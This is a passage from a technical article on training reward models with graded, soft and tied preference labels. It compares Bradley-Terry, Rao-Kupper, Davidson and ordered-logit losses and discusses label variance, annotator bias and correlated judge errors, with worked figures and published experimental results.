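This is Jensen's inequality, which applies because a supremum of linear functions is convex. Averaging over the fine labels, signs and comparisons gives R(coarse) ≥ R(fine). Intuitively, with coarse labels the search can pick a different reward model for each outcome of the coin flips, and so fit noise that the fine labels don't contain.

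The theorem orders upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. A toy case with one comparison illustrates this. Suppose p* = 0.8 and the family has only two reward models, with Δ = 1 and Δ = −1. Their losses are 1.313 − z and 0.313 + z, respectively. The complexity is half the average gap between the two losses, or the average of |1 − 2z|/2. Training picks the model with the lower loss, choosing at random if they tie, and picking the wrong one raises the expected loss by 0.6.

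| Labels | Variance | Complexity R | Average excess loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| {0, 0.5, 1} | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1} | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| exactly p* | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Moving from two grades to three lowers the complexity but not the error, because a label of 0.5 makes training choose at random. Moving from three to five removes the error but leaves the complexity at 0.3, so the theorem's inequality is not strict. Even a strict drop in R would not guarantee a more accurate reward model, and for large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually much larger than the actual error.

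A related result from knowledge distillation, the practice of training a small model on a larger one's predicted probabilities, has the same gap. Menon and colleagues observed in 2021 that the average training loss varies less when the labels are true class probabilities than when they are single sampled classes. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) attributes this to the law of total variance, but objects that this doesn't explain why minimising a loss with lower variance should make the trained model more accurate. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises the same line of work as showing that the trained model also has lower variance. For a linear reward model, we can check directly whether the lower variance carries over from the loss to the trained model.

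### The variance of the fitted rewards

Return to the fit of a reward model's last layer, where Δ = θ·x, and start with one feature and one weight θ. At the fitted value, the slopes of the loss sum to zero:

Σ (σ(θ̂xᵢ) − zᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, σ(θxᵢ) = pᵢ* at the true weight θ. With many comparisons θ̂ is close to θ, so a straight-line approximation to σ is accurate, and its slope at the true reward difference is pᵢ*(1 − pᵢ*). Substituting this and solving for the error gives

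θ̂ − θ ≈ Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ*) xᵢ / Σ pᵢ*(1 − pᵢ*) xᵢ².

Write vᵢ for the variance of the label on comparison i, given that comparison. If labels on different comparisons are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Σ vᵢ xᵢ² / (Σ pᵢ*(1 − pᵢ*) xᵢ²)².

The denominator comes from the curvature of the loss and is the same for every unbiased scale. Only the numerator depends on the grades, through the label variance vᵢ. For binary labels, vᵢ = pᵢ*(1 − pᵢ*), and the expression reduces to the usual variance of a logistic regression, 1 / Σ pᵢ*(1 − pᵢ*) xᵢ².

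Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, each with xᵢ = 1 and p* = 0.8, so the true θ is log 4, or 1.39. The typical error of θ̂ is 0.079 with binary labels, 0.048 with three grades and 0.020 with five. A developer using binary labels would need 16,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.020.

With many features, the variance becomes a matrix, H⁻¹MH⁻¹/n. H is the average of p*(1 − p*) x xᵀ over comparisons, and M is the average of v x xᵀ. Because no unbiased label has a larger v than a binary one, graded labels cannot increase the variance of any predicted reward difference in this approximation. They reduce it if they lower v on comparisons that matter for that prediction. (Standard logistic regression software reports H⁻¹/n, which overstates the uncertainty when labels are graded.)

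The gain depends on how p* varies across comparisons. With Gaussian features and true reward differences that have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples, the average label variance is 0.207 for binary labels, 0.044 for three grades and 0.010 for five grades in quarters. The variance of the direction of θ falls in the same proportion, so one three-grade label is worth about 4.7 binary labels, and one five-grade label is worth about 20.

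If no θ can reproduce p*, the earlier term (L + V/m)/n also applies to graded labels. Finer grades lower V and more labels per comparison raise m, but neither changes the mismatch L.

Label noise also disturbs training. Developers usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each small batch of examples. Even at the best possible Δ, the slope on a single comparison is p* − z, so noisy labels keep pushing the model away from the optimum. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) analyse the extreme case in which a classifier learns from exact class probabilities. They prove that, if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, it has the same optimum as one trained on sampled classes, but the slope there is zero on every example, so the noise disappears. Under the same condition,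 graded labels would remove part of this noise from reward model training.

### What annotators would have to know

For one graded label to carry as much information as 20 binary choices, annotators must use only the grades nearest to p*, which requires each of them to know to within a quarter what share of the population would prefer A. That is a demanding assumption, and many people will instead report how strongly they themselves lean towards A.

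In the earlier population, half the people would choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, so p* = 0.6. If each person reports their own probability, rounded at random to one of the two nearest grades so that the expected grade equals that probability, the labels are still unbiased. But people still disagree with each other, however fine the grades are.

| Scale | Variance if everyone reports the population's share | Variance if everyone reports their own leaning |
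|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| {0, 0.5, 1} | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1} | 0.015 | 0.103 |
| any number from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the last column, grading removes at most the 0.15 of variance due to inconsistency, and the 0.09 due to disagreement remains. A five-grade label is worth 2.3 binary labels, and a perfectly precise one is worth 2.7. If everyone were certain of their own preference, so that 60% always chose A and 40% always chose B, grades would not reduce the variance.

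A developer with a fixed budget for labeling new comparisons from the same source gains from using grades if they raise the cost of a label by a smaller factor than they reduce its variance. By these figures, a five-grade label is worth buying in this population if it costs less than roughly 2.3 times as much as a binary one.

### An experiment with four scales

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of graded labels on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They used Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons that records only the winner of each. To obtain graded labels, they scored the responses with an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. They divided each difference in score by a constant, applied σ and treated the result as p*.

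They then drew labels on four scales. One gave p* itself. The others were {0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1}, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0, 1}, with labels drawn at random from the two nearest grades so that they averaged p*. For each combination of model and scale, they trained five times and tested the result on 1,024 held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models. The 2024 preprint gives these average accuracies:

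| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| {0, 0.5, 1} | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| {0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1} | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| exactly p* | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.3 points for Llama and 0.2 to 1.1 points for Gemma, so the advantage of graded labels over binary ones is clear for both. Adding a single middle grade accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. That fits the calculation above, in which the third grade removed nearly 80% of the label variance. Going from three grades to five made no measurable difference for Gemma.

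Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) conclude in both the preprint and the published version that finer feedback also helps on data from the training distribution, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy on the held-out comparisons differed by at most half a point between scales, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 0.8 points. The models' cross-entropy loss against p* was only slightly lower with exact labels than with binary ones, at 0.571 versus 0.574 for Llama.

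This pattern is a little awkward for the theory, because the complexity bound and the variance formula both concern new comparisons from the same source as the training data. Lower variance could still explain the larger gains on RewardBench. In a linear fit, label noise causes the largest errors in the weights of features that seldom vary in the training data, and these errors show up only on comparisons where those features vary. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The 27-billion-parameter model also led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so a small model that learned the larger model's probabilities more precisely had a good chance of scoring well there.

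The size of the gain also depends on how noisy Liu, Pan and colleagues made the binary labels. They divided the scores by 20/3, which brings p* much closer to one half. A loss of 0.571 is the best any model could achieve if every comparison had a p* of about 0.74. Simulated binary labels would then contradict the larger model's ranking about a quarter of the time, and two of them on the same comparison would agree only about 60% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's human labelers. Without the division, the same typical difference in score would put p* at about 0.999, and binary labels would have almost no variance for finer grades to reduce.

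The simulation drew each label with mean p*, so the labels were marginally unbiased by construction. The results are evidence that less noisy labels can produce a better reward model, but the experiment didn't test whether people supply labels with these properties. A second experiment in the paper, on the share of tied comparisons in the training data, also used simulated labels.

Evidence from human grades is less encouraging. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained three language models on each of two datasets in which people had graded comparisons on a seven-level scale. In five of the six cases, the soft-label loss with a fixed number for each grade had a lower average score on RewardBench than their preferred method, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, at 72.2% against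 84.3%. This suggests that fixed numbers are often a poor way to use grades, but the main comparison can't show whether grades helped at all, because it includes no reward model trained on the choices alone. Afsharrad and colleagues also object that fixed numbers don't explain how a person decides between "slightly better" and "better". Marginal unbiasedness doesn't explain this either, since it restricts only the average label.

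## Models and losses for ties and graded answers

The Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, so an annotator who finds two responses equally good must pick one, or the developer must discard the annotator's answer. Statisticians extended the model to ties in the 1960s, and others have since extended it to any number of grades. Many developers instead keep the ordinary loss and adjust it according to the grade.

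### Ties as a third answer

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a judge perceives Δ plus random noise and declares a tie if the result is within a threshold α of zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the probabilities in terms of rewards:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

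P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(Δ − α) σ(−Δ − α).

Setting α to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model. With α = log 3, or about 1.10, two equally good responses tie half the time. Davidson's 1970 alternative sets the probability of a tie to 2ν times the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, where ν controls how common ties are. This keeps the odds of A winning rather than B at e^Δ, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

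The two models have different implications for a developer who has ties but wants to fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the true Δ is 1:

| Model of the answers | A wins | Tie | B wins | Fitted Δ if ties are discarded | Fitted Δ if ties count as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, α = log 3 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

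Discarding ties raises variance because it leaves less data. If Davidson's model is right, it causes no bias. If Rao and Kupper's is right, it also inflates the estimated reward differences, because the remaining answers come from people who perceived a large difference.

Coding ties as 0.5 shrinks the estimate of Δ under both models. Without the option to tie, a Rao-Kupper judge would choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, but the average label is 0.68. The average is lower because about 62% of the judges who declare a tie perceive a faint difference in A's favour and would pick A if they had to choose, while the coding gives A only half of each tie. Marginal unbiasedness therefore fails even though every judge answers honestly.

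Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, the shrinkage does not change the ranking. The probability that A wins is σ(Δ/2)² and the probability of a tie is 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2), as if each annotator cast two independent votes and reported a tie when the votes differed. Apart from an additive constant, this model's loss is twice the soft-label loss with ties coded as 0.5 and every Δ halved. The soft-label loss therefore gives differences half as large, and halving β corrects the scale when training the policy.

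Afsharrad and colleagues extend the perceptual threshold to longer scales by using several thresholds. An annotator answers "slightly better" when the perceived difference falls between one pair of thresholds and "better" when it falls between the next. This is an ordered logit model, and with three answers and symmetric thresholds it is the Rao-Kupper model. A seven-level scale needs only three threshold values if the thresholds are symmetric around zero, and training estimates them together with the rewards. If the model can place every training example between the correct thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a constant above 1 always lowers the loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds.

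### A general family for graded answers

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, take a different route to graded answers. They developed their method for Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos on a 21-level scale. Let g be a graded answer, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. A base distribution f(g) describes how people would answer if the two responses were equally good. The model then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(gΔ) and rescales:

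P(g | Δ) = f(g) e^(gΔ) / Σₕ f(h) e^(hΔ).

The sum is over all possible answers h, and becomes an integral if answers are continuous. A positive Δ shifts probability towards answers that favour A, especially those that favour it most strongly.

Several familiar models are special cases:

- If the base puts probability one half on each of g = 1/2 and g = −1/2, the probability of a win for A is e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)) = σ(Δ), which is the Bradley-Terry model. (Fageot and colleagues code wins and losses as 1 and −1, which only changes the units of reward.)
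- Adding a third answer at g = 0 gives Davidson's model. The Rao-Kupper model is not in the family, because its odds of a win for A against a win for B are not an exponential function of Δ.
- If the base is a normal distribution with variance 1, the tilted distribution is normal with mean Δ and the same variance. Apart from a constant, the loss is (g − Δ)²/2, so the fit is ordinary least squares.

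Write Φ(Δ) for the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Dropping a term that doesn't depend on Δ, the loss on one answer is

Φ(Δ) − gΔ.

The slope of Φ at Δ is the average answer that the model predicts, and the second derivative of Φ is the variance of that answer. The variance is positive unless everybody always gives the same answer, so the loss is strictly convex in Δ. When developers train only the last layer of a reward model, Δ is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in the weights too, and training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best fit. This guarantee doesn't hold if they retrain the whole network.

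The base also determines how much a mistaken click can change the estimated scores. With a bounded scale, the slope of the loss on any answer is bounded. Fageot and colleagues prove that, if a Gaussian prior also pulls the scores towards zero, changing one comparison can move the estimated scores only by a limited amount. Least squares has no such limit, because its slope grows in proportion to the error.

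The soft-label loss has the same form and keeps the Φ of the binary model, but it allows answers between a win and a loss. It matches σ(Δ) to the average label. A model from the family with a base for graded answers instead matches Φ′(Δ) to the average grade, and Φ′ depends on the assumed base. A wrong base can distort the fitted reward differences even if the average grades are accurate.

### Soft labels, margins and weights

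Developers have three common ways of adding grades to the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose an annotator calls A "better", the middle of three grades between "slightly better" and "much better". Using typical values that Afsharrad and colleagues list, a developer could

- train on a soft label of 0.85, with the loss log(1 + e^Δ) − 0.85Δ,
- subtract a margin of 2 from the reward difference, with the loss −log σ(Δ − 2), or
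- multiply the ordinary loss by a weight of 2, with the loss −2 log σ(Δ).

The Llama 2 team tried margins. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weighted loss, in which a weight of 2 has the same effect as including the comparison twice. In the table below, a negative slope means training on the comparison pushes Δ up.

| Use of the grade "better" | Loss at Δ = 1 | Slope at Δ = 1 | Slope at Δ = 3 | Δ with the lowest loss |
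|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.05 | none |
| Soft label of 0.85 | 0.46 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 1.73 |
| Margin of 2 | 1.31 | −0.73 | −0.27 | none |
| Weight of 2 | 0.63 | −0.54 | −0.09 | none |

Only the soft label gives the reward difference Δ a finite target, and at Δ = 3 it pushes Δ back down. The loss with a margin still pushes Δ up at that point, as hard as the ordinary loss does at Δ = 1, even though the margin is often described as a gap that Δ must exceed.

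The three methods can rank the same two responses differently. Suppose six of ten people call A "slightly better" and the other four call B "much better". The soft labels are 0.75 for the six and 0.05 for the four, and the margin and the weight are both 1 for the six and 3 for the four.

| Use of the grades | Fitted Δ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.41 | A |
| Soft labels | −0.12 | B |
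| Margins | 0.40 | A |
| Weights | −0.69 | B |

Weighting turns six votes against four into six against twelve. If the target is p*, the true share of people who prefer A, this is a bias, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it. A developer may want strong preferences to count for more, but weights of 1 and 3 don't generally recover the average reward either. The soft labels average 0.47, so they are unbiased for p* only if p* is 0.47, which is doubtful when six out of ten chose A.

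Margins give almost the right Δ here only by luck. If all ten people had used the grade "better", still split six to four, a margin of 2 would have raised Δ from 0.41 to 1.40. The margin loss for a win is the Rao-Kupper formula with α = 2. The Rao-Kupper model also predicts many ties at that threshold, and those ties would keep the rewards close together. A dataset with margins but no ties lacks this effect.

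### Results with human grades

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the ordinary, margin and weighted losses on grades from people. The scale had six grades and no option for a tie. For each comparison, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of comparisons because even these three were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 comparisons for training.

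They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested it on RewardBench. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. When they started from a model already fitted by least squares to ratings of helpfulness, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. (Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a comparison loss and a least-squares loss together and report that each improves the other.)

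The advantage of weighting is small and may not carry over to the policy. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of answers to difficult user prompts, with a margin of error of about three points. Their filtering removed most of the disagreement between annotators, so the experiment provides little evidence about comparisons that divide annotators, where weights and margins cause the most bias.

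For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. They adopted the weighted loss because of the 2024 result, without testing the losses again, and again left comparisons with an average of zero out of training. They also argue that RewardBench is no longer a useful test for strong reward models, because the best ones exceed 95% and some correct answers can be identified by their formatting. A gain of 1.2 points on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence.

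The new dataset also shows a risk of fixed weights. Grades from one annotation company clustered around "better" in either direction, while grades from another clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. If training was the cause, a weighted loss gives one company's annotators more influence for no good reason.

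The experiments in which Afsharrad and colleagues found soft labels wanting also covered margins and weights. Averaging each method's results over their three models and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, gives:

| Use of the grade | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels with fixed codes | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Fixed margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Fixed weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
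| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Learned symmetric thresholds did best on average but came first in only seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Weights scored higher than margins on RewardBench but lower on RM-Bench. Soft labels had the lowest averages, yet they scored higher than every other method on RewardBench when Zephyr-7B was trained on HelpSteer2. The results vary too much for differences of one or two points to establish which loss is better.

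The asymmetric version estimates separate thresholds for answers that favour the first and the second response. It can represent an annotator's habit of favouring one position, but it has twice as many thresholds to estimate. Its lower scores suggest that the extra flexibility did not help overall on these datasets.

A separate analysis of Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2 includes the ordinary loss. The model trained with that loss ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 282 for the model with learned symmetric thresholds, which is some evidence that the grades themselves helped. Afsharrad and colleagues also stress that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87%. Part of that fall may come from a difference in scale, because the two losses put rewards on different scales and the penalty on large thresholds favours a smaller one.

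### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied comparisons to the training data, which none of these studies shows. They used DPO on translation and summarisation. For the translation task, they generated 32 candidates for each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst candidates as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie.

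Ordinary DPO did worse when Chen and colleagues added the near-ties with the slightly better version marked as the winner. Marking them as ties and using either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model avoided this drop in performance. The tie models performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and kept the policy closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues set ν to 1, so their Davidson runs are equivalent to DPO with ties coded as 0.5 and β halved. The results therefore support soft labels for ties as much as they support an explicit tie model.

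Liu, Pan and colleagues varied the share of ties in a reward model's training data, giving each tie a soft label of 0.5. They held the total at 32,768 comparisons, so each added tie meant one fewer comparison that had a winner. They simulated the labels, as in their experiment with four scales.

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
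|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, every mixture beat training without ties. The gain was clearer for Gemma than for Llama, whose results varied by up to 1.8 points between runs. On RewardBench, Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, but some other mixtures did worse than training without ties.

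Training only on ties failed because giving every response the same score minimises the loss. Ties show which differences between responses don't matter, but only comparisons with a winner show which differences make a response better.

Ties had a much larger effect on confidence than on accuracy. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss against the probabilities of the larger model that supplied the labels. Without ties, this loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so both models were badly overconfident despite ranking most pairs correctly. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.33 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma.

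This test is demanding because it fixes the total number of comparisons. In practice, a developer who discards ties usually ends up with a smaller dataset, so keeping them should help more than it did here. But a simulated tie reliably means that the larger model scored the two responses similarly, whereas a person may answer "same" because they are confused or in a hurry. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which also fits a Bradley-Terry model with ties, lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation.

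### Choosing between a tie model and soft labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against using the Rao-Kupper model for reward modelling because it adds a parameter that developers have to tune, longer scales need more such parameters, and a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate their thresholds from the data during training, which answers part of this objection. But the estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that all annotators share the same thresholds. If one person says "same" far more readily than another, no single α describes both, and the fitted rewards can be biased.

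Soft labels need no thresholds and no theory of how people choose a grade, but the developer has to supply numbers that are right on average for every comparison. Numbers too close to 0.5 shrink the reward differences and numbers that are too extreme inflate them, however many labels the developer collects.

To help decide how to model ties, a developer could run a small experiment, asking annotators who answer "same" to pick a response anyway. If they pick A and B equally often, even on comparisons where most other people prefer A, 0.5 is the right code for a tie. If they lean towards A, as the Rao-Kupper model predicts, coding ties as 0.5 understates the difference between the responses, and a model with a threshold is likely to fit better.

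## Bias in finer labels from misread scales, shared errors and model predictions

A finer label can be much less noisy than a binary one and still give a worse estimate if it is slightly wrong on average and the developer has enough data. For a comparison with p* = 0.8, a binary label has a variance of 0.16. Suppose a graded label has a variance of only 0.01 but averages 0.85, a bias of 0.05. Averaging m independent labels then gives a mean squared error of 0.16/m for binary labels and 0.01/m + 0.05² for graded ones.

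| Labels | Error with binary labels | Error with graded labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1600 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0160 | 0.0035 |
| 60 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 600 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |

The two errors are equal when 0.15/m = 0.05², which gives 60 labels. This break-even point is the difference in variance divided by the squared bias, so doubling the bias to 0.10 lowers it to 15 labels, and halving the bias to 0.025 raises it to 240.

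Hardly any comparison gets 60 labels, but a reward model also learns about each comparison from similar ones. In a linear fit with d weights and n comparisons, the average variance of a predicted probability is roughly d/n times the variance of one label, as if each prediction averaged about n/d labels. With 4,096 weights in the last layer, 60,000 comparisons provide about 15 labels per prediction, and graded labels with a bias of 0.05 would still be better. They would lose their advantage at about 250,000 comparisons.

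This calculation assumes that the labels err in the same direction on similar comparisons. If the errors differ in direction, they partly cancel and behave more like noise. A bias that only rescales the rewards is also fairly harmless, since a developer can correct for it by adjusting β. The damaging biases depend on the content of the responses.

### Grades and scales that people read differently

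Suppose a developer codes "slightly better" as 0.75, but annotators use it for differences on which 90% of people agree. This could easily happen with a typo correction, which is a small improvement that nearly everybody prefers. If every annotator calls the correction "slightly better", the label has no variance but a bias of −0.15. Binary labels on the same comparison have a variance of 0.09, so an average of only four of them is equally accurate.

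The fitted reward difference for the typo is log 3, or 1.10, when it should be log 9, or 2.20. Suppose that 80% of people prefer a friendlier tone and that the graded labels for tone are accurate, giving a reward difference of 1.39. The reward model will score a friendly answer with the typo above a neutral answer without it, even though 69% of people would choose the neutral answer under the Bradley-Terry model.

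To check the code, the developer could show new annotators a sample of "slightly better" comparisons and require them to pick one response in each. With 400 choices, the estimated share who agree would typically be off by 1.5 percentage points. But this checks only the sample average. If half the comparisons are typos with 90% agreement and half are matters of style with 60%, a code of 0.75 passes the check, but marginal unbiasedness fails for both.

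Numerical scales add another problem, because people use the numbers differently. One person may rate nearly everything between 70 and 90 while another uses the range from 10 to 90. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits one rater at a time. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and first trained one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. The method then fits a straight line for each person:

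rating = slope × reward + offset + noise.

A line fitted to six ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each person's slope and offset towards the average for the group. Let τ² be the true variance of, say, the offset between people, and s² the sampling variance of one person's estimate. The weight on the person's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

and the rest goes to the group average. This biases the estimates for unusual people, but the expected squared error falls to τ²s²/(τ² + s²), which is lower than either τ² or s². In PRISM, τ² is about 116 for the offset, and s² is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. Someone with five ratings gets a weight of 0.51, and the expected squared error is 57, compared with 110 for their own estimate and 116 for the group average. Someone with 50 ratings gets a weight of 0.91, so shrinkage makes little difference.

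Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 people. The typical error was 25.5 points with a single line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage. Shrinkage thus had an error 8.6% lower than the single line, but most of that reduction came from giving people separate lines. The reduction was 7.6% when Raj fitted the lines on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, and 5.9% when whole conversations were held out. The method did worse than the single line with only three ratings per person, and needed about five to do better. Even with all the data, it made predictions worse for 28% of people.

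These figures overstate the benefit for learning from comparisons. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%, and a person's offset cancels when you subtract their rating of one response from their rating of another. A positive slope doesn't change the order of the scores either, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the method. Slopes do affect the size of the differences. Raj reports that the cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero and a minority of people accounted for the gain. On MultiPref, where people graded comparisons instead of rating single answers, the method reduced error by only 0.5%.

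Raj also relabelled comparisons with the corrected rewards and used DPO to train new policies on the relabelled comparisons. For Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points on comparisons from people outside the training data. Since the correction almost never changes which response scores higher for a given person, much of that gain may come from replacing noisy human choices with a model's predictions.

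It is also unclear whether a steep slope means that a person spreads their ratings more widely across the scale or cares more about the difference. Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM's slopes to differences in values. If so, a developer who divided each person's ratings by their slope to put them on a common scale could remove real differences in strength of preference, which would bias an estimate of the average reward.

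### Errors that annotators share

Even perfectly understood grades don't average out well if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each of m labels has variance v and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/m.

The second term approaches zero as m grows, leaving only the first. The m labels are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labels are equivalent to slightly fewer than ten independent ones.

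Finer grades may not reduce the error that all annotators share, which averaging more labels doesn't remove. Suppose a binary label has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.008 comes from shared error, so the correlation between annotators' errors is 0.05. If a finer scale reduces the total variance to 0.01 by removing only private noise, the shared 0.008 remains and the correlation rises to 0.8. A single graded label then has one-sixteenth the variance of a single binary label. But when 20 labels of each kind are averaged, the variances are 0.0081 for graded labels and 0.0156 for binary ones, a difference of less than a factor of two.

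A shared error counts as variance if a new dataset would change it, and as bias if not. If one team received confusing instructions, a second team with better ones would make different errors, and the developer could average over teams. If nearly everybody available for hire favours long answers, every new dataset will contain the same error, which biases any estimate of what the public prefers.

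Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could cause both problems. They suggest that people who spend long periods with distressing material may start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their model, a fraction f of labels come from people in this state, which changes their probability of choosing a response by δ. The average preference shifts by fδ, however many labels the developer collects. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

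Correlation between annotators also reduces the information they provide. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent people. The typical error of an estimated share near one half is then about 7 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would be hard to detect. Checking whether annotators agree with each other wouldn't help much, because people with the same bias agree.

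These values of f, δ and ρ are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. By this argument, a modest shared shift would matter if it existed. Developers could look for one in their own records, for example by testing whether the same annotators' choices drift during a session after they see many distressing prompts.

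Language models used as judges make highly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave the same items to nine models from seven developers. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, the average correlation between their errors was 0.44, which made the nine votes equivalent to about two independent votes. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and an expected 99.5% for the majority if the models had erred independently.

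Using models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli also reports that human panels are worth four to six independent votes, but that estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled human answers. This procedure accounts for some items being hard for everybody, but it would miss errors that particular annotators share because they work under the same conditions. The estimate therefore isn't good evidence that human errors are nearly independent.

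Adding more model judges also cannot make up for a difference between what models and people prefer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well models predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight language models did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

### Labels predicted by a model

A developer can also train on a model's predicted probabilities instead of people's recorded choices. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model learns from the predictions of a "teacher" trained on human labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotators as judge. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as replacing the human preference probability with an AI's, and cite work in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost.

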